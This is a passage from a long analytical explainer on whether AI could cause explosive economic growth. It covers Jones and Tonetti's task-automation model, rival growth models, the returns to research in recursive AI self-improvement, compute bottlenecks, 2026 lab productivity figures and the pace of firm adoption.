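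The Foundation for American Innovation objects that this result depends on returns to capital not diminishing at all. If doubling the number of machines slightly less than doubles output, perhaps because land is scarce, growth from investment alone eventually fades. This is correct if technology stays fixed, but improving technology can make up for some of the lost returns. Whether growth fades then depends on how much it can make up for.

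### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti try to measure how much past automation contributed to US growth, then use the result to simulate the future. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below come from version 0.4 of their paper, dated 29 March 2026, which is the latest full text and carries a warning that the numbers may change.

In the model, people and machines are perfect substitutes within a task, so a firm automates a task once a machine can do it as cheaply as a worker. Tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3. People and machines can both improve, at rates that vary by task.

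At that moment the firm gains nothing, because the task costs the same by hand as by machine (say, $100). The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people. If the machine's productivity rises by 3.6% a year and the worker's doesn't rise, the task costs about $49 after 20 years instead of $100. Jones and Tonetti compare this with asking how much of economic growth comes from new companies. Apple and Google added almost nothing in their first year, but counting all their later growth gives a very different answer.

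TFP growth in the model has two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The baseline is how much people improve at their tasks plus everything else that affects productivity, such as better products or a worse allocation of resources. To estimate it, Jones and Tonetti need the automation rate, the percentage of remaining human tasks automated each year. By their count, machines did about a third of private business tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which gives a rate of 1.7% a year.

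Standard growth accounts imply that labour became 2.3% more productive each year. Automation at 1.7% a year explains 1.7 / (1 − 0.3), or 2.4 points, because it concentrates workers on fewer tasks. This leaves a baseline of about −0.1%. TFP nevertheless grew by 1.2% a year, so with capital's share of income at 35%, machines must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people.

Jones and Tonetti then imagine that machines kept improving after 1950 but never took over another task. They estimate that at least 87% of TFP growth in private business would have disappeared. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of the tasks, and capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of ending at 42%. They also estimate the effect of stopping automation in individual industries. Stopping it in 1987 removes at least 57% of TFP growth in motor vehicles, 50% in retail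 and 20% in computer manufacturing. Stopping it in 1950 removes at least 28% in agriculture.

The 87% includes growth that also depended on inventing better machines, so their contribution wasn't limited to the other 13%. The machines had to improve before anyone could use them for more tasks, and most of the gain came from further improvement after they took over those tasks. The calculation also assumes that inventors would have improved machines at the same pace even if nobody could put them to new uses, which Jones and Tonetti acknowledge is unrealistic.

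### How reliable is the history?

The automation rate is the weakest part of this history. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry, then to estimate how far machines had taken over each one in different decades. They take an unweighted average of the answers and call the result a "heroic measurement". In their appendix, a prompt about car factories includes an instruction to consider "the fraction of farms" that had automated a task. They plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

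With σ at 0.3, an error of 0.1 points in the yearly automation rate changes the estimated gap between machine and human improvement by about 0.4 points. Jones and Tonetti test the case where the true rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate.

| Private business since 1950 | ChatGPT's automation rate | Half that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline productivity growth, at most | −0.1% a year | 1.1% a year |
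| Machines improve faster than people by at least | 3.6 points a year | 0.1 points a year |

At half the rate, nearly all TFP growth could have come from better-skilled people and other sources, which leaves almost no evidence that machines improved quickly. For software, the minimum gap becomes negative. The values in the table are bounds, so machines could still have improved quickly. The paper gives no estimate of lost growth for this case.

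The result is less sensitive to σ. At σ = 0.1, stopping automation in 1950 removes at least 57% of TFP growth. At σ = 0.5, it removes 134%, so productivity would have fallen.

The calculation also assumes that firms usually automate tasks with at least average labour costs. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec's observation that tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and the reverse. Chess and large calculations are hard for people, while evolution has made people good at walking and seeing. The assumption is plausible and testable.

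### Three endings at two speeds

For the simulations, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends part of its output on finding ideas, with λ at 1 and φ at −2, so the returns to research are one third. Ideas improve machines quickly and people slowly. Because research uses the same mix of people and machines as the rest of the economy, automation speeds up both production and research. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output. The higher output funds more research, which improves the machines further.

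Jones and Tonetti simulate this loop at two speeds. In one simulation, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as in private business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve 9.5 points a year faster, as in computer manufacturing. People improve by 0.5% a year in both, a value that Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection.

They also consider three possible endings, because past automation gives little information about the last few tasks.

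| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth, before the endings diverge | 2.5% in 2075 | over 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Machines eventually do every task | growth explodes after 2100 | infinite output before 2060 |
| People always do about 3% of tasks | growth eventually falls towards 0.5% | growth eventually falls towards 0.5% |
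| Human tasks shrink towards zero but never disappear | growth rises very slowly towards 19% | infinite output by about 2060 |

In the slower simulation, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than under constant growth, and the three endings look the same for about 75 years. At the historical automation rate, the human share of tasks would take about 109 years to fall from 19% to 3%, so it hardly matters before then whether people keep that last 3%.

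Part of this slight acceleration may not come from automation. The simulation starts with a drag of 0.6 points a year from "other" productivity, taken from the historical accounts, and assumes it slowly fades to zero. This fading alone would eventually raise growth by about 0.6 points, slightly more than the whole rise from 2.0% to 2.5%.

The faster simulation shows that growth could take about 40 years to explode once all of an economy's machines start improving the way computers do. Its date of 2060 for the explosion is not a forecast, because the simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual US trend.

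Earlier and later figures differ. In their February abstract, Jones and Tonetti estimated that machines improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than human and other productivity combined. Balsinde, in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarises a talk from that month in which automation accounted for around half of past growth, and full automation led to infinite income in about two centuries. Slides that Charles Jones presented on 1 May 2026 show slightly faster growth than version 0.4. In the fast simulation, which he calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth rises from 4.7% to 7.3% and then 13%, compared with 4.2%, 6.1% and 9.6% in version 0.4. These revisions don't change the broad conclusion, but a few percentage points of growth make a large difference over decades. At the last point marked on the chart in each source, income per person is 23.5 times its old trend in the May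 slides and 7.4 times in version 0.4.

### What decides whether growth explodes

Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback loop in one number, Φ. If total output grows by 1%, it pays for more research and more machines, and these eventually raise output per person by Φ%. In the case where human tasks shrink but never disappear,

Φ = r × (θ_L + θ_K × s/(1 − s))

where r is the returns to research and s is capital's long-run share of income, about 36%. The values θ_L and θ_K are the percentage improvements in people and machines from 1% more ideas. People improve by 0.5%. Machines improve by 4.13% in the slow simulation, which gives a Φ of 0.95, and by 9.96% in the fast one, which gives 2.06.

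If Φ is below 1, each round of the loop adds less than the last, and growth settles at Φ × n / (1 − Φ), where n is the population growth rate. If n is 1% and Φ is 0.95, long-run growth is 19% a year. If Φ is above 1, each round adds more than the last, and growth keeps accelerating.

Even with a Φ of 2.06, the explosion takes decades. A simple equation with the same feedback and starting growth rate reaches infinity in 23 years. The full model takes about 40, because some tasks still need people, and these limit output until machines take them over.

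The slow simulation is very close to the dividing line. If Φ were 0.90 instead of 0.95, long-run growth would be 9% instead of 19%, and at 1.01 growth would explode. Jones and Tonetti also give an approximate formula that relates Φ to data:

Φ ≈ (human improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / initial growth of total output

With human improvement at 0.5%, automation at 1.7% and initial growth at 3%, Φ is roughly 1. If the true automation rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, Φ is about 0.57 and long-run growth is only 1.3% a year. If the estimate is right but σ is 0.5, Φ is 1.3 and growth explodes. Both changes are within the range of uncertainty. The data therefore support slow acceleration over the next few decades much better than they support any particular long-run outcome.

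### Models that predict faster growth

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, 2023) reaches a very different conclusion. It considers AI that can broadly replace human workers. Companies could build such workers like any other machine, so labour would stop being scarce. If the economy doubled its machines and AI workers, it would produce twice as much with existing technology and have twice as many researchers. With returns to research of 0.32, the estimate from Bloom's team, technology would eventually become 1.25 times as good, and output would rise 2.5 times. The next doubling would then take less time than the last.

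This argument still holds if land and other fixed inputs reduce the returns to capital. The Foundation for American Innovation reports that Erdil and Besiroglu find faster-than-exponential growth with a capital exponent as low as 0.68. At that threshold, better technology exactly offsets the diminishing returns to machines. Fixed inputs would therefore need an exponent above 0.32 (1 − 0.68) to prevent such growth, far more than land's share of income in rich countries today.

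The threshold depends on a production function in which σ is 1, so fixed inputs never become a stronger bottleneck. If σ is below 1, land, energy or minerals would take a growing share of costs as everything else became abundant, just as human tasks do in the weak-link model. The Foundation for American Innovation also doubts that returns to research would stay at 0.32 with vastly more AI researchers, and expects them to approach zero without a major breakthrough. Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth plausible but think high confidence in it is unwarranted, partly because of regulation, physical bottlenecks and uncertainty about how fast automation could happen.

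*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024), ranks tasks by complexity and lets machines take over increasingly complex ones. If the distribution of complexity has a thick tail, like a Pareto distribution, people always have work to do. For example, if each doubling of machine ability automates the same fraction of the remaining tasks, steady progress in AI produces the steady automation described by Aghion and his co-authors. But if there is a most complex task that people can do, machines eventually reach it, and output becomes proportional to capital. The paper's scenarios put this point 20 years away, or five in an aggressive version. After that, output grows much faster, while wages collapse because people no longer do anything that machines can't.

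In the GATE model (2025), built by the research organisation Epoch AI, the pace of automation depends on computing power. Investment buys more chips and better software, and this greater effective computing power lets AI do a larger share of tasks. The resulting output pays for more computing. A planner chooses how much to invest for the long-run benefit of consumers. The 30% growth forecast discussed earlier comes from this model. GATE also treats tasks as poor substitutes, so bottlenecks can still limit growth. Growth is fast because the model assumes that enough computing power can remove every bottleneck, and that society invests on the scale needed to do so.

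A long tail of human tasks doesn't necessarily prevent explosive growth. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models AI that learns from data produced by ordinary work. For instance, a firm that transcribes more calls collects more recordings to train on. With a fixed amount of capital, the share of tasks that people do shrinks as a power law, for example from 20% after 10 years to 10% after 20 and 5% after 40. If firms can accumulate capital, output in the model still reaches infinity at a finite date, because data both improve existing machines and help them take over new tasks. This is a theorem about the model and doesn't predict a date, so it is consistent with a long delay.

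### Criticisms of the weak-link forecast

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI. He wrote before version 0.4 appeared, in response to an earlier forecast that output would be 4% higher by 2040. He accepts the model as a way to study past automation, but thinks it leaves out several reasons for faster growth:

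- Companies have strong incentives to aim research at the tasks that hold them back, whereas ideas in the model improve machines across all tasks.
- AI could make research itself more effective, by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. The values of λ and φ would then no longer match the past.
- AI agents may be more like an additional supply of workers than like ordinary machines.
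- AI may help people do bottleneck tasks better, even where it can't replace them.
- The model has a single stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI research that specifically improves AI.

Jones and Tonetti could answer some of these points within their model. Companies have always had reasons to work on their bottlenecks, so the historical automation rate already reflects those efforts. An AI agent that does a worker's task counts as capital taking over the task, so more agents would raise the automation rate without requiring a different kind of model. Jones and Tonetti try to represent this higher rate in their simulation based on the computer industry.

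Coey's point about research is harder to dismiss. If AI raised the returns to research from one third to one half and everything else stayed the same, Φ in the slow simulation would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, enough for an explosion. His point about helping workers also matters, because when people always keep some tasks, long-run growth depends entirely on how fast they improve at those tasks, and the 0.5% rate is an assumption. Jones and Tonetti suspect that today's graduates would not be much better than those of 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer. But their estimate that human improvement was small depends on ChatGPT's automation rate. And if AI can coach a nurse through a difficult procedure, past improvement may be a poor guide to future improvement.

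The blogger Bayesian Investor heard Jones present the forecast and disagrees mainly about pace. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or calming a patient with dementia. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to let AI exceed human productivity by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth depends on, and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. On this view σ hardly matters, because energy and other physical inputs, rather than people, would soon limit growth.

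Bayesian Investor's post offers two main pieces of evidence. The first, which is correct, is that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, so they contain almost no effect of recent AI. The second is the research organisation METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete grows exponentially. This is weaker evidence about robots, because METR's measurements come mostly from software tasks, and the claim that the same trend applies to physical work is Bayesian Investor's own. The post does cite research on robot dexterity, but a robot that succeeds in a demonstration is still far from one that electricians' customers would pay for.

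Jones's slides offer two precedents for a slower transition. In 2005 driverless cars completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency, but more than 20 years later people still do most of the driving. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists and they earn more, since they do much besides reading scans. Both examples involve systems built for one job. A robot that could learn many jobs might spread faster because each new task would need less engineering, so the precedents justify caution about a fast transition but don't rule it out.

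### The assumptions that separate the forecasts

Bayesian Investor believes that Jones's model would produce growth similar to the blogger's forecast if it used faster automation. In a rough calculation of the speed required, output per worker grows at about 1.43 times the rate at which machines take over the remaining human tasks. This assumes that σ is 0.3, the capital share is stable and people's productivity does not improve in any other way.

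| Share of remaining human tasks taken over each year | Growth in output per worker | Time for human tasks to fall from 19% to 3% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (private business since 1950) | 2.4% | 109 years |
| 4% (about the rate in the computer industry) | 5.7% | 46 years |
| 7% | 10% | 26 years |
| 21% | 30% | 9 years |

Growth of 30% therefore requires automation about 12 times as fast as in the past. A higher σ reduces the requirement somewhat. At σ = 0.5, machines would need to take on 15% of the remaining tasks each year. These figures are only a guide, because capital's share of income would probably rise during such rapid automation. But they show that reasonable disagreement about σ can't explain most of the gap between 2.5% and 30% growth.

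The final few tasks matter more for the long run than for the next decade. In both Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios and GATE, machines can do every task within a few decades. Jones and Tonetti leave open whether the last tasks are ever automated, and in their slow simulation the answer makes no visible difference this century. In an economy that automates 21% of the remaining tasks each year, the answer would start to matter in about nine years. Charles Jones says that growth can't speed up much until machines have removed the vast majority of weak links.

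Forecasters can agree about what AI will be able to do and still disagree about how quickly it will take over tasks. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, economists' disagreement about AI's effects came mainly from what they thought highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from how fast they thought AI would improve. Jones and Tonetti count a task as automated when machines do it, whereas Bayesian Investor relies mostly on evidence of what machines can do. Machines may be able to do a task years before firms use them for it, because a firm has to buy the machines, rearrange the work and trust the results.

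A careful survey of tasks could distinguish the two views long before the outcome of automation is known. By Jones and Tonetti's measure, people would still do about 17% of all tasks after five years at the historical rate, but less than 7% after five years at 21% a year.

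## Whether AI research can accelerate itself

Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out AI's research into improving AI. Many AI developers expect this research to speed up everything else. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. But AI may become harder to improve as it gets better, so each generation could gain less than the last even if machines did all the work.

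AI research that accelerates itself is usually called recursive self-improvement. METR (2026) points out that some people use the term for any help AI gives its developers, and others only for growth that keeps speeding up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) asks instead whether AI progress could show a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that it keeps getting faster without any growth in staff or computing power.

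### The loop and its condition

AI software improves partly through algorithms that need less computing power for the same result. If a company doubles its software's efficiency, chips that ran 1,000 AI researchers can run 2,000, who then improve the software further. Tom Davidson of Forethought told Transformer, in *When AI starts writing itself*, that fewer than a hundred top human researchers may be behind today's biggest AI innovations. Thousands of equally good AI researchers would enlarge that group enormously.

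The idea production function gives the condition for acceleration. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and R the research effort that goes into it. If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, R rises in proportion to A. The yearly increase in A is then proportional to A^λ × A^φ, and dividing by A gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ + φ − 1)

Growth speeds up as the software improves if λ + φ is above 1, and slows down if it is below 1. As long as φ is below 1, λ + φ is above 1 exactly when r, or λ/(1 − φ), is above 1.

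Suppose a company increases its research effort by 1%. If r is 0.7, its software eventually becomes 0.7% more efficient. That is equivalent to 0.7% more researchers, who eventually add another 0.49%. That gain leads to another of 0.34%, and so on, for a total of 2.3%. If r is 1.3, the successive gains are 1.3%, 1.7%, 2.2% and 2.9%, and they keep growing.

The table shows how long each doubling of software efficiency takes if the first takes six months and λ is 1.

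| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 8.1 months | 5.1 months |
| Third | 10.9 months | 4.4 months |
| Fifth | 19.7 months | 3.2 months |
| Tenth | 87 months | 1.4 months |
| All ten together | 27 years | 2.7 years |

At r = 1.3 the equation gives infinite efficiency after about 41 months, or about six and a half years if λ is 0.5. Real software would stop short of that, because any given task needs some minimum amount of computing. The equation also ignores the weeks or months it takes to train each new model.

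Progress can be fast even if r is below 1. Suppose r is 0.7 and the company's computing power grows by 10% a year. If AI does all the research, software efficiency eventually grows by about 25% a year, compared with 7% if better software didn't add to research effort. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise finds that rapid progress can occur without self-amplification, and that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration. In the r = 1.3 column, each doubling is only 15% shorter than the last, which noisy measurements could easily hide.

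### Estimates of r for AI software

When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both efficiency and effort to be tripling each year, which puts r at about 1, the threshold. They approximate the growth in effort from the growth in laboratories' staff and in the world's stock of AI chips.

The software figure is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold improvement a year, depending on the size of the models and how much of the development process each estimate covers. If research effort triples each year, these estimates imply an r between about 0.4 and 2.1.

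Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) surveyed ways of estimating such returns in *Estimating Idea Production*, with software among their case studies. They thought r could be above 1, but the evidence was mixed. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) report estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges also extend below it.

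Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson are more optimistic about r. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* they conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above 1. A later model by Davidson and Thomas Houlden uses a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

Eth and Davidson measure research effort by the number of human researchers, which leaves out the computing power used for experiments. If software efficiency triples each year while staff doubles, r appears to be 1.6. If half the research budget goes on computing power, which grows 3.3-fold a year, r falls to 1.2. The correction is larger where computing power has grown much faster than staff. We therefore can't tell from these estimates whether the true value of r is above or below 1.

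### Computing power as the bottleneck

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and better software doesn't give them more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development computing in 2024 for the final training of its models. The rest went to experiments and other runs that didn't directly produce a released model.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) study how easily more researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, as measured by the elasticity of substitution between the two (σ). They derive the condition on σ for software quality to grow explosively with a fixed number of chips.

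| Value of σ | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ + φ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ) × λ + φ > 1, where γ is computing's share of research costs |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |

In the first case, the basic loop, growth speeds up only if r exceeds 1. In the second, research also needs computing power, which weakens the loop. With λ = 1 and r = 1.3, growth then speeds up only if computing makes up less than 23% of research costs.

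When σ is below 1, computing power limits research effort no matter how many AI researchers there are. An explosion then requires φ to be above 1, but in that case a fixed number of human researchers would also produce ever faster progress. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing, a laboratory should use about σ% more computing per researcher. Their first estimate of σ was 2.6, so researchers can easily replace computing power. But when they measured computing by the number of experiments a laboratory can run at the scale of its largest models, the estimate was −0.1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that laboratories need researchers and computing in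 fixed proportion.

The result reverses because a unit of computing became much cheaper while a frontier-scale experiment became more expensive. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper, but training a leading model takes 100 times as much of it, so one full-scale experiment costs ten times as much. Suppose also that the laboratory now spends a larger share of its budget on computing. Measured by the price of a unit of computing, the laboratory shifted its spending towards an input that had become cheaper, which implies that the two inputs are good substitutes. Measured by the price of an experiment, it shifted its spending towards an input that had become more expensive, which implies that they are poor substitutes.

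The data aren't enough to determine which measure is right. Whitfill and Wu assume that every laboratory's research computing was always a third of its training computing, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimates could change if that ratio varied over time, but not if it were constant at a different value. The higher estimate is also sensitive to their choices of data and method, falling to 1.5 when they use only data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing differently. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out 1.

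If a technique that works in a small model reliably works in a large one, researchers can test many ideas with little compute. Eth and Davidson add that better algorithms have historically made experiments more efficient, so the same chips can run more of them. This helps if researchers need experiments of a given quality, but not if they always need to test at the full scale of the latest model, because the same algorithms make that model more powerful too.

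Some algorithms may also be useful only with more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite research finding that algorithms improved AI's efficiency faster at large scales than at small ones. If this pattern were extreme, a company with a fixed number of chips would eventually stop benefiting from better algorithms, however many its AI researchers discovered.

### Chips, money and the wider economy

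Besides doing software research, AI could improve AI by designing better chips and helping factories make more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a probability of about 50% that the software loop alone could sustain accelerating progress. The figures are about 65% for better chip technology and 80% for greater chip production. All three are judgements rather than statistical estimates.

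Several loops can together accelerate progress even if none of them could do so alone. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, progress accelerates if the strengths of the software loop and the economic loops add up to more than 1. If r for fully automated software research is 0.7, the economic loops need to contribute just over 0.3. One economic loop, in which AI's earnings pay for more computing power, is slower than the software loop because companies have to build chip factories and power supplies.

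*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the effect of automating research across the whole economy. Research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite output within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

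The simulation assumes that software research is fully automated. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) predicts that AI will automate most AI research within a few years but describes full automation only as a possibility. In their literature review, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, while automating research might not. The six-year figure is therefore not a forecast, though it shows that a small amount of automation elsewhere can matter a great deal.

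### Does the history of science apply to AI?

In 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* that science is already a self-improving system. Scientists invent tools that help them make more discoveries, yet progress stays roughly steady while the number of scientists grows exponentially. He expected AI to face the same obstacles, because each advance makes the next one harder and new bottlenecks keep appearing. He also argued that much of human intelligence is in books, tools and institutions, so a better brain achieves little on its own.

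The philosopher David Thorstad makes similar points in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He cites the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find and observes that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, weather prediction and other fields.

Diminishing returns don't by themselves prevent acceleration. Research productivity for chips has fallen for decades, yet r for chips is about 5. If chips had done the research themselves, with research effort growing in proportion to their density, progress would have sped up despite the falling productivity. Chollet and Thorstad would need to show that r for AI software is below 1, and the historical figures for science as a whole can't establish that. An r well below 1 is possible, though, since the estimate for the US economy is about a third.

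Thorstad's point about linear gains also depends on the scale used to measure them. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten. Linear gains on such a scale can be exponential gains in performance. Whether AI research can accelerate itself depends on how much extra research a more capable system can do.

Chollet's point about the environment is harder to answer. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that nobody can get good at solving problems without access to them, and that real problems come from slow contact with the world. An AI that improves itself inside a data centre might then get much better at benchmarks without becoming a better manager or biologist. Cunningham and colleagues consider this plausible. They separate the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that raise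 economic output, and show that the narrow abilities can accelerate without the broad ones. Programming and mathematics would probably benefit first, because a computer can check the results quickly.

AI research could also accelerate itself for a while and then slow down. If a chip already runs a piece of software at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick low-hanging fruit. An agent may quickly find the easy improvements to an algorithm and leave people with the hard ones. A burst of progress after a laboratory introduces such agents would then be a level effect, meaning a one-time gain that doesn't raise the long-run rate of progress.

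### Measurements from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score, to estimate how strong the loop is now. They multiply three numbers:

- the returns to research, r, which they put at 1
- the increase in research effort from one more index point
- the index points gained from better software, about seven for each tripling of efficiency

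Each index point has to raise research effort by at least 15% for the product to exceed 1. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. If that was the gain over the whole period, each point added about 9%, which puts the product at a little under 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening.

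They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. With those values, the same calculation shows that the loop would have to become roughly four to seven times stronger. Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, similarly estimates five to ten times, though he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

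Other reasonable inputs reverse the conclusion. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below the 9% in the calculation. The 9% is also an average. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the recent gain would be about 19% per point. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower r. METR calls the calibration very loose and says it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

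Epoch's index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, close to the trend since 2024. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos made about six months' progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of the index, while outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch's. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version includes more coding and agent tasks. If so, the difference is what one would expect from a narrow acceleration.

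The laboratories' figures for their own use of AI have risen much faster, but all of them are self-reported:

- Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the company's merged code at over 80% in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025.
- Anthropic also reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. It used its own models to make these ratings.
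- OpenAI's median researcher used about $600 of AI a day by late August 2026, compared with almost nothing in February, according to a chart described by Willison (2026).
- OpenAI also reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

Most of these figures measure how much AI the laboratories use, not how much faster their research goes, and the GitHub data on code and releases showed that the two can differ greatly. Claude's share is also only 26%, so people do most of the work. If 26% were Claude's share of research costs and σ were 0.5, even infinitely productive AI would make research only 1.35 times as fast, or 1.8 times if Anthropic could spend the savings on more staff and computing.

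Reports from November 2026 suggest a larger effect. Anthropic had earlier found no sustained twofold acceleration, but Woodhouse's *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* reports that the company now thinks its pace could be twice that of 2024–25. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* describes a report on Anthropic's research in which METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If both estimates are right, Anthropic's pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times its 2024–25 pace. METR is an outside organisation, but it relied on Anthropic's version of the index and on unpublished data.

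This weakens Naam's argument that AI progress shows no sign of speeding up, but work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas still supports his argument about diminishing returns. Noahpinion reports their finding that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. As with chips, this is compatible with an r above or below 1.

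The METR report led several forecasters to expect powerful AI sooner. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at a little below 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting.

The pace of progress could double because of a feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself, or because of one large improvement in AI's usefulness whose effect will fade as research gets harder. METR is confident that a third explanation, faster growth in the computing power used for training, didn't cause the acceleration that began in late 2025. Researchers would have to see whether progress keeps speeding up when a laboratory's staff and computing power stay the same to distinguish the other two.

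## Investment, demand and adoption

Even if AI research does speed itself up, GDP rises only when firms use the results, investors pay for the machines and customers want what the machines make. Moll and Imas stress that nothing in standard growth theory rules out double-digit growth. Even a slightly extended version of a model that undergraduates learn produces an explosion once machines replace labour. Their objection is that such models assume several things that are unlikely to hold over the next 10 to 15 years:

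- Firms automate quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines make, rather than on things that still need human labour or scarce materials.
- Someone buys the output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, which makes technology improve explosively.

Moll and Imas say that all five conditions must hold, which seems too strict for automated research. In the earlier calculation for a fully automated economy, growth reached 11% after machine productivity doubled once. Doubts about whether AI research can keep accelerating therefore matter more for forecasts of 30% growth than for forecasts of 10%.

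Cyberattacks probably matter less than the other conditions, at least directly. If an economy is growing by 10% a year, an attack that permanently destroys 5% of output sets it back by about six months. To cut growth from 15% to 10%, attacks would have to destroy a further 4% of output every year. Fear of attacks could do more harm, for example if banks refuse to give AI systems access to their accounts.

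Moll has also bet on his view. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if US real GDP per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, at any time up to the end of 2033. Otherwise Moll and Andrew Ho win. Measuring from the previous peak excludes recoveries from recessions. If GDP per person fell by 15% and then returned to its old level within a year, that 18% growth wouldn't count.

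The fast-growth side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it would break even on average if its chance of winning were 20%. The bet doesn't fully test Moll and Imas's claim about double-digit growth, because growth of 12% a year would prove them wrong but Moll would still win.

### Adoption

Moll and Imas suspect many people expect very fast growth because they extrapolate from their immediate surroundings to the rest of the economy. Most firms have changed much less than software companies. The share of US firms that tell the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that pace, half of all firms would use AI by 2031. Adoption often speeds up after a slow start, but in these figures a firm that uses AI only to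 draft advertisements counts as much as one that has rebuilt its whole operation around it.

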